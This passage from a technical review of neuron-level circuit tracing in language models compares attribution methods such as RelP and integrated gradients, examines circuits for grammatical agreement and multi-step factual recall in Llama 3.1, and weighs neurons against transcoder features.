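| Setting the source to zero | 2.08 |

The ordinary gradient credits the source with more than the target's entire activation. Integrated gradients, the method that most circuit studies use, avoids this by averaging the gradient while the source's activation rises from zero to its real value:

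$$\mathrm{IG}_{s\to t} = v_s\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}\right|_{\alpha v_s} d\alpha$$

When only one neuron varies, this integral equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero. In practice, researchers approximate it with a few steps. Arora and colleagues used ten, each with its own backward pass, and cite earlier work that found the method is noisy in deep models and needs a lot of computation to be accurate.

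RelP and ablation differ here because RelP divides the target's activation between the source and everything else, while ablation measures how much activation is lost when one of them is removed. Setting the source to zero removes 2.08 of the target's activation, and removing everything except the source would remove 2.26. These effects add up to far more than the target's activation of 2.64 because the target depends on both contributions together. RelP's scores add up correctly, but they can understate the effect of setting a single neuron to zero.

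RelP also works for GPT-2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze the factor Φ(z) in GELU, the equivalent of σ(z) in Swish. For a layer-0 source and a layer-1 target in GPT-2 XL, the direct edge score is then

$$E = \Phi(z)\,\frac{a\,c}{s}$$

which is the source's contribution to the target's input, scaled by Φ(z). In the earlier "court" example, the source adds 0.6 to a total input of 2. The edge score is 0.59, while setting the source to zero lowers the target's activation by about 0.67. Researchers can calculate the second number exactly for neighbouring layers, so RelP is more useful when many layers separate the neurons.

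Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP predicts the effects of real interventions, using 100 prompts of the Mary and John type. They swapped the two names and copied activations from one version into the other. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

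The gap isn't always that large. Arora and colleagues also ran a benchmark on Llama 3.1 that ranks attention heads and whole MLP blocks. RelP and the best method based on ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08. Two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection had an error of 0.74. None of these tests checks the score of a single edge between two neurons.

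### Testing the circuit as a whole

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers test the resulting circuit by ablation in the original model, with nothing frozen. They let the neurons in the circuit keep their own activations, replace all the others with averages and measure m again. They also do the reverse, replacing only the neurons in the circuit. The two tests give two scores:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

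Here m(M) is the result for the full model, m(∅) is the result with every neuron set to its average, m(C) is the result with only the circuit intact, and m(C̄) is the result with everything intact except the circuit. Each result is averaged over many sentences.

Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 4 points and has no preference when all neurons are set to their averages. If the circuit alone favours the correct verb by 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still favours the correct verb by 0.4 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

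A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If the model has two independent sets of neurons that can each do the task, either set alone will have high faithfulness, but removing it will change little.

### Singular and plural subjects

Arora and colleagues applied this to subject–verb agreement, where the category is grammatical number. The model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". The benchmark has four sentence templates, including simple ones such as "The parents" and longer ones with relative clauses. For each template, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to test it.

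They compared MLP activations with MLP outputs, which earlier studies had not always distinguished. The MLP activations are the activations of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. The MLP outputs are the 4,096 coordinates of the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream. With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs at similar performance. The same was true of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

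A likely reason is that the activation function works on each neuron separately, which pushes training towards making single neurons useful. No similar pressure applies to individual coordinates of the output, so information about number can be spread over many of them. This may also explain why neurons looked much less promising in earlier work. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, for example, needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance on a similar task in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model.

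With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two, so a six-token sentence in Llama has about 2.75 million neurons in total. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when the circuit search used no contrasting sentences.

The 200 neurons are enough to tell singular from plural in these sentences, but they could not produce a verb on their own. Only neurons count as parts of the circuit, so the embedding and attention still work normally. Because every sentence in a set follows the same template, the averages also preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

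### Neurons that carry grammatical number

To see what such neurons respond to, Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. They used automatic labels from Choi and colleagues' catalogue and read the passages that most strongly activated each neuron.

| Neuron | Token | Attribution | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, neuron 4140 | "secretaries" | 0.112 | Plural nouns in several languages |
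| Layer 19, neuron 12056 | "secretaries" | 0.151 | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" (negative activation) |
| Layer 30, neuron 11158 | "cars" | 0.516 | "It" (positive); Russian nouns and pronouns (negative) |
| Layer 29, neuron 10537 | "cars" | 0.357 | Tokens before a form of "be", in several languages |
| Layer 30, neuron 13476 | "cars" | 0.268 | The end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" (positive); plural forms in other languages (negative) |

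The neurons at the subject and the preposition are generally in the middle layers and encode the number of the noun. The most important neurons at "cars", where the model predicts the verb, are in the last layers and encode the number of the verb.

The two sentences in a pair are identical after the subject. If a neuron at "cars" activates differently in the two versions, attention must have brought in information about "secretary" or "secretaries". The category therefore moves between tokens as well as between layers, which a comparison of two neurons' core tokens could not detect. "Cars" is plural in both versions, so a neuron that responded to any plural token would not help choose the verb.

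This doesn't prove that neuron 4140 passes information about the plural to neuron 11158. The table gives each neuron's contribution to the prediction but doesn't measure the edges between neurons, and attention could carry grammatical number directly from the subject's embedding. The labels are also uncertain. The automatic label for neuron 4140's positive activations mentions words for qualities or categories, and the researchers recognised the plural nouns only when they read the passages. They already knew that the neuron was important for grammatical number, which may have made the pattern easier to see.

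### How many edges the circuit needs

Arora and colleagues tested the edges separately. They started with the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, which allow up to about 500,000 edges per sentence, and removed the weaker edges. Direct edges scored with RelP worked best, reaching just over 80 percent faithfulness with roughly 100,000 edges. (The paper calls this 10 percent of the candidates, although it is 20 percent of 500,000.) Integrated gradients did worse, as did a version of RelP that counted routes through other neurons.

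This is about 100 edges per neuron, so a circuit with few neurons can still be densely connected. If GPT-2 XL's neurons depend on as many others as Llama's seem to in this task, the ten sources per target in the Pichat group's studies would explain only part of a target's activation. The comparison is loose, because the Llama edges span many layers and tokens.

### From Dallas to Austin

The most detailed example in the study is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, though the question doesn't mention Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced this kind of reasoning in a Claude model using learned features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 similar questions.

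They explained the sum of the five highest output scores and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 percent of it. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
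| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | The word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Contexts that mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | Words ending in "un" |

In the circuit, information about the city leads to information about the state, which combines with the request for a capital to produce "Austin". The order of the layers is compatible with this. The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the first Texas neuron is in layer 6, and the neurons that promote "Austin" are in the last two layers.

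The individual neurons don't separate these steps as cleanly. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to places across Texas. The second therefore already responds to a broader category that includes Dallas, one layer before the first Texas neuron. This looks like the transmission that the GPT-2 XL studies propose, in which a group of place names feeds a neuron for the state they share.

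To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except the State group changed the model's top answer, and the five changes matched the groups' supposed roles. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. These are strong interventions. A factor of −4 reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its size, which may never happen in ordinary text. The researchers also chose a factor for each group.

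Changing a single neuron could also switch the model's answer. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value. In most of the 50 questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently found the right state but no longer gave its capital.

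*ADAG* provides a gentler test, because it only sets activations to zero. Its automated method groups neurons by which input tokens they depend on and which outputs they promote, then has language models label the groups. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons from the capitals questions into 64 groups and silenced them one at a time:

| Group set to zero | Effect on the Dallas question |
|---|---|
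| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| First token of a capital city | "Texas" 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| Suppression of southern capitals | "Austin" 98.4% |

Silencing most of the other groups of neurons had little effect on the top answers. The answer "Oklahoma" may be the first word of Oklahoma City, the capital of the state north of Texas. If so, silencing the Dallas and Texas neurons disrupted the model's information about the state but not its ability to name a capital. "Austin" was still the most likely answer with those neurons silenced, so other neurons or attention must also have supplied information about Texas.

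These experiments show that the groups affect the answer in the expected way. Both measured the model's output, though, so they did not directly test whether the Dallas neurons pass their category to the Texas neurons. A direct test would measure how the Texas neurons' activations change when the Dallas neurons are silenced.

### From words to broader categories

Another experiment in the same study suggests how categories may broaden with depth. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, and looked for neurons whose attribution separated one kind of prompt from the rest. Neurons for individual concepts were in the early and middle layers. One in layer 2 has a label that mentions both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria" (cold). Neurons for a shared attribute, such as temperature, appeared only in the middle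 layers. Neuron 13885 in layer 14 contributed more to every temperature prompt than to any prompt about size or speed.

This order is consistent with neurons for "hot" and "cold" feeding a neuron for temperature. But the researchers didn't report edges between them, and the temperature neuron could get the same information through attention.

A neuron's role can also depend on the task. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 has a label about years ending in 7, but when the model solved addition problems, it contributed mostly to sums ending in 7. Its attribution was higher for a sum ending in 7 than for a sum ending in another digit in 99 percent of comparisons. Together, the label and the attribution suggest that the neuron's broader category is numbers ending in 7.

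### Amino acids as token categories

Small sets of neurons can also account for behaviour in models trained on very different kinds of data. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3, a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on proteins. Its tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They hid one amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in a protein, sometimes with small differences between the copies, and had the model predict it.

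They first found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks that preserved 85 percent of the model's performance on inexact repeats. They then used a form of integrated gradients to rank the neurons in each of the circuit's MLP layers. The top 3 percent or so, together with the circuit's attention heads, preserved about 80 percent of the model's performance.

Some of these neurons respond to a single amino acid, and others to groups of amino acids that have similar chemical properties or often replace each other in evolution. These are token categories in the sense used for GPT-2 XL, but researchers can check them against an independent standard, because biologists already have tables of how readily one amino acid replaces another. Labels for categories of English words usually depend on someone's judgement.

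Pomerants and colleagues found that in the early layers, these neurons help build a description of the sequence. In the middle layers, attention heads find the matching position in the other copy and retrieve the amino acid there. The study covers only cases that the model got right, which were 79 percent of the inexact repeats. It also ranks neurons by their effect on the final prediction, so it doesn't identify which early neuron feeds which later one.

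### What a traced circuit can miss

Because RelP freezes the attention pattern, it does not count a neuron's effect on where an attention head attends, however large that effect is. In the example from Gurnee and colleagues, a neuron reduces a head's output in this way. Freezing the normalisation scale similarly leaves out the main effect of the last-layer confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Ablation in the original model would include both effects, but only if the researcher already had a reason to test those neurons.

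Thresholds can also exclude neurons that have a large combined effect. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, 300 neurons that contribute 0.3 percent each could account for 90 percent of a prediction without any of them appearing in the circuit. This could plausibly happen with categories that many near-duplicate neurons represent.

Researchers may also remove neurons with large scores. Arora and colleagues left 12 neurons out of their circuits because they were active in every dataset and at many tokens, and seemed to provide no task-specific information. One of these, neuron 4255 in layer 9, had an average attribution of 10 to 13.5 percent, depending on the answer, in an experiment on how the model infers a user's gender. Leaving such neurons out makes a circuit easier to read, but the remaining paths explain less of the output.

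A circuit can score well on tests without showing how the model normally works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that optimising circuits only for small size and task performance may produce misleading explanations. The post is about models trained to have very few nonzero weights, and a pruning method that searches for small circuits in them. RelP doesn't optimise a circuit this way, but the agreement test also gives high scores to small circuits that perform well on a few templates.

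A circuit also covers only the behaviour that the researcher chose. A neuron for legal words would probably be missing from the agreement circuit, even if it strongly affects many later neurons, because legal vocabulary rarely changes whether a verb should be singular. To trace the path from neuron 3721 to neuron 121 in GPT-2 XL, a researcher would need to calculate edge scores for neuron 121's activation on many ordinary sentences containing words such as "allegedly". The average scores would show which sources usually matter, and the spread would show how much their effects vary between sentences.

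## Choosing between neurons and learned features

Most recent circuit studies trace learned features instead of neurons. Researchers get these features by training a second network to split a layer's activity into many more units than the layer has neurons, with only a few active at a time. One reason is polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. Neuron 113 in GPT-2 XL is active on "whiskey", "Croatia" and "Cinderella", so a path that ends at this neuron doesn't show which kind of word the source supplied. If several neurons share the category of European countries, a combination of them might respond to countries alone. Learned features also do better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe this as the main motive for the switch.

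### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector x from the model, such as the output of an MLP block, and rebuilds it from a few active features:

$$f = g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each feature has an encoder, which is one row of the first matrix and works like a read vector, and a decoder, which is one column of the second matrix and works like a write vector. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero. In the simplest version, g replaces negative numbers with zero and training penalises the total activation. A TopK network keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU network gives each feature its own threshold.

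A transcoder has the same two matrices but a different task. It takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can stand in for the whole block. This gives simple connections between layers. If feature i in layer 0 has activation f and decoder d, and feature j in layer 1 has encoder e, the first adds

$$\frac{f_i}{s}\; d_i^\top \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, e_j$$

to the input of the second. This is the formula for connection strength between neurons, with features in their place. The activation and the scale s depend on the text, and everything else is fixed. SAEs on the outputs of the two MLP blocks have no such fixed connection, because all of layer 1's neurons, with their nonlinear activation function, stand between the two sets of features.

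The prediction is never exact, so circuit studies usually add an unlabeled "error" component for whatever the features miss. Arora and colleagues give this as one reason to stay with neurons, along with the cost of training and two known faults of learned features, splitting and absorption. Splitting divides one category into several narrower features. Absorption occurs when a general feature stops responding to tokens that a narrower one covers. For example, a feature for legal words might be inactive on "plaintiff" because another feature responds only to that word. In a comparison of source and target categories, "plaintiff" would then seem not to have passed to the target.

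### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with learned features, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Circuits made of features often contained nearly the same units as circuits made of neurons. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. In Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions, even the best match among 20,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

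All these models have gated neurons, which have two read vectors, so the researchers first had to find a single direction to compare with the encoder. When the gate input is large and positive, a small change in the normalised stream x affects the activation mainly along

$$(r_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x)\, r_{\mathrm{gate}} + (r_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\, r_{\mathrm{in}}$$

If the two inputs are about equally large, this points along the sum of the read vectors when the activation is positive and along their difference when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

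A neuron's activation predicts when a learned feature is active better if both the feature's encoder and its decoder match the neuron. One test used features of Gemma 3 4B whose decoders closely matched a neuron. It measured the probability that the neuron is more active on a token where the feature is active than on one where the feature is inactive, so 0.5 is chance. The median was about 0.61 for features with an encoder cosine between 0.3 and 0.5, and at least 0.98 for those above 0.7. The features were also more selective than their neurons. In layer 22, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, even when the neuron was counted as active only if it was among the 32 most active in the layer.

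### More agreement in late layers

The table gives the share of active features that were neuron features, averaged over each half of the model, for six of the 13 transcoders:

| Model and transcoder | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, fewer features active per token | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, more features active per token | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
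| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

Across all 13, the median share was 27 percent in the first half and 51 percent in the second. The share fell with depth in only two. In the sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the share was near zero in the earliest layers and passed 50 percent around the middle of the model.

These percentages are shares of activations, so features that are active more often count for more. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were 9 percent of the sparser transcoder's features but 64 percent of its activations, because they were active more than ten times as often as the others. A feature for a rare category is therefore much less likely to be a copy of a neuron than the activation percentages suggest.

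The two Gemma 3 4B rows describe the same neurons, but the early share is nearly twice as high with one transcoder as with the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the early figures depend on how training starts and proceeds. They trained transcoders for layer 22 whose encoders started as slightly noisy copies of neurons' read directions, and the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. Low agreement may therefore reflect the transcoder's training as well as what the model's neurons do.

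### Retraining and derivatives

If a feature corresponds to something real in the model, it should reappear when someone trains the transcoder again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting values, and counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in the other run. Of about 262,000 features, roughly 20,400 were stable, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. Nearly 90 percent of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. Increasing the number of features to a million added only 1,600 stable ones.

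However, the test is harder for features that have kept part of their random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder of this size, the median cosine between a non-neuron feature's encoder and its own starting value was still 0.48 after training. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same direction, but each encoder keeps a cosine of p with its own random start. The cosine between the two encoders is then only

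$$1 - p^2$$

which falls below 0.7 once p exceeds about 0.55. Because the observed values of p were spread almost evenly over the whole range, nearly half of the non-neuron features could not have passed, whatever they had learned.

JumpReLU transcoders, which make up most of the 13 public ones, gave a different result. At the same width, about 67,000 features were stable but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. The claim that only neuron features are stable therefore fits their TopK transcoders much better than their JumpReLU ones.

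They also compared derivatives. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate, and a good imitation of the layer should have a similar one. For the MLP and a transcoder, these matrices are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \sum_i w_i\, (\nabla a_i)^\top, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} d_j\, e_j^\top$$

In layer 22, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features reached only 0.05. The comparison favours neuron features somewhat, because the true matrix has one term per neuron and a neuron feature nearly copies such a term. Still, the other features could have added up to the true matrix, but they didn't. A Jacobian describes only very small changes, so this result doesn't show how the features would respond to a change as large as silencing a source.

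One of their case studies includes such an intervention. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, and silencing them reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. In one transcoder, 87 features wrote in the same directions. Removing all of them reduced accuracy to 30.6 percent, but removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons left it at 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. Yet removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. The 24 features seem to have been able to partly compensate for the loss of the 63, which is hard to explain if they are only artefacts.

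### Where learned features do better

Transcoders reproduce a layer's output more accurately than a small set of neurons does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the real output. Adding a trained linear correction to each layer brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the layer outputs were still less accurate. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce has no effect on the model's behaviour. However, the comparison is uneven because they trained the correction partly to match the original predictions and describe no such adjustment for the transcoders.

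Learned features have a clearer advantage on narrow categories. The researchers took 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked in layers 0 to 5 for the single unit that best distinguished each pair from texts with only one of the two words. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair:

| Units | Passage contains the word pair |
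|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B transcoder, ordinary TopK | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B transcoder, trained at several widths at once | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B neurons | 20.1% |

The Qwen rows show that a transcoder doesn't automatically find such features. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small blocks and uses only some of them for each token. It therefore has far more neurons per layer, which may be why some respond to specific word pairs.

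On 113 broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or a programming language, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder feature in every model tested. But a neuron or feature can do well on such a task without specifically representing the concept, as the word pairs show.

The earlier example of the Russian word for "red" shows how a feature can separate the categories of a polysemantic neuron. Neuron 5039 in layer 22 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", and neuron 7405 responds to colours in general. One transcoder had a feature whose strongest activations were all on "red". The feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the write vector of neuron 5039 alone, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' write vectors, mainly those of 5039 and 7405. The feature works roughly like an intersection of these two neurons'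 categories.

### Consequences for the GPT-2 XL studies

In the newer models, neurons and learned features usually agree least in early layers, and the Pichat group studied the early layers of GPT-2 XL. If GPT-2 XL is similar, many of the categories that matter there may be represented by groups of neurons rather than single neurons, which would also fit the mixed lists of core tokens.

The word-pair test gives the most direct evidence, because it covers the first six layers. In layer 0 of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron scored 0.891 on average at detecting a pair, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Eight neurons together scored 0.991, about the same as the best single transcoder feature at 0.988, so the neurons contained the information, but it was spread across several of them.

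This affects the measurement of connections. Suppose a source feature's decoder is a sum of neurons' write vectors with weights α, and a target feature's encoder is a sum of read vectors with weights β. The connection strength between the features is

$$c_{\mathrm{features}} = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i\, \beta_j\, c_{ij}$$

where c_ij is the connection strength between source neuron i and target neuron j. If four neurons in layer 0 share a category with four neurons in layer 1, all the weights are 0.5 and each of the 16 connections has a strength of 0.1, the features have a connection strength of 0.4. If the four vectors on each side are equally long and at right angles, the combined vectors are no longer than the originals, so this isn't an effect of scale. None of the 16 connections might be strong enough to make a target's list of ten sources, although together they transmit the category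 well.

The GPT-2 XL results about neurons can still be right if learned features are the better unit, because the core tokens of connected neurons overlap either way. But a pair such as neurons 3721 and 121 may be only one part of a connection between two larger groups of neurons.

GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in ways that could change the result. Its GELU neurons lack the strong negative activations of gated neurons, it is smaller than most of the models in the comparison, and its training data are older. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not include a GPT-2 model, but someone could at least repeat the comparison in the same model family, using the public transcoders for every layer of GPT-2 small.

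### Neurons that recur in other models

Researchers can also find neurons worth tracing by looking for the same neuron in a separately trained model. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values. Nandan and colleagues followed such neurons through training and found that over 80 percent still recurred at later stages.

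Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to different model families with up to about 30 billion parameters. They ran two models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons across the two models. Two neurons counted as shared, or "Rosetta neurons", if each was the other's best match. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches may be weak. But scrambling the order of one model's activations left only 20 to 100 matches, so most of the thousands found without scrambling were not due to chance.

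The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared would be a third to a half as large.

The shared neurons also became more selective with scale. Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's write vector favours a few vocabulary tokens over all others. In three model families, this selectivity rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed low for the rest. The measure is less informative for early layers, where write vectors rarely correspond to output tokens, but a second measure, based on the neurons' inputs, gave a similar result in Pythia models. When functions from a six-language collection were ranked by the activation of one shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B, the ranking picked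 out the JavaScript functions almost exactly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. A comparison neuron from the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09.

They explain both trends as competition for a limited number of neurons. In their model, the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r^−β, and s_r measures how completely a single neuron is devoted to it. The network solves

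$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that each further improvement to an already clean feature is worth less. The number of features with a sufficiently clean neuron then grows as N^(1/β), and the most important of them become steadily cleaner, while the rest remain mixed. Since β is free, the model can fit any exponent below 1, so the rise in selectivity is a better test of it than the growth in number.

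In Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for Gemma 3, neurons seem to become more important with size. Two thirds of the way through the network, neuron features accounted for 58 percent of activations in the 1B model and 83 percent in the 27B model. This does not necessarily contradict the first study, which measures what fraction of neurons recur, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski measure what fraction of a transcoder's activity copies neurons. The larger Gemma also has three times as many neurons per layer for the same number of transcoder features, which leaves more neurons to copy.

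Dravid and colleagues matched GPT-2 XL with Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, but they report how the matches were distributed across layers only for other models, where the distribution followed no consistent pattern. Checking whether neurons 3721 and 121 have counterparts in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B would be an easy first step. If the neurons do, they are more likely to have a stable category of their own.

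### Which unit to trace

Neurons are the better starting point in the middle and late layers of a newer model, or when the claim is about neurons. They are also the only practical choice for following a connection through many stages of training, since learned features would require a separate transcoder for each stage. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping roughly the 64 most active neurons in a layer.

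Learned features are more useful than neurons in early layers, for narrow categories such as word pairs, and when a neuron has several unrelated groups of tokens. The researcher should train the transcoder at least twice and rely mainly on features that reappear across runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against a transcoder with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which is 25,600 features per layer for GPT-2 XL.

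For an important claim, it is worth tracing both. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't amount to two independent confirmations, because a transcoder learns from the output of the same neurons. Disagreement can have several causes:

| Result | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong path between neurons, none between features | The neurons connect through a different category, or the transcoder misses the connection | The transcoder's error on the shared tokens, and the effect of silencing the source neuron |
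| Strong path between features, none between single neurons | Several neurons share the category, or the feature is an artefact | Whether the feature reappears after retraining, and the effect of silencing the matching neurons together |
| Both find a path, but with different tokens | The neuron is polysemantic, or the feature has split or absorbed part of the category | Activations across the full range, not only the highest |

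For neurons 3721 and 121, the researcher could find the layer-0 features that are active on "allegedly" and "claimed" and identify the group of neurons whose write vectors best reconstruct those features' decoders. The researcher could then silence neuron 3721 alone, then the whole group, and compare how far neuron 121's activation falls on those words. If silencing neuron 3721 alone causes most of the drop, the pair is a reasonable unit to trace. If the drop appears only when the whole group is silenced, the features describe the connection better than the pair does.
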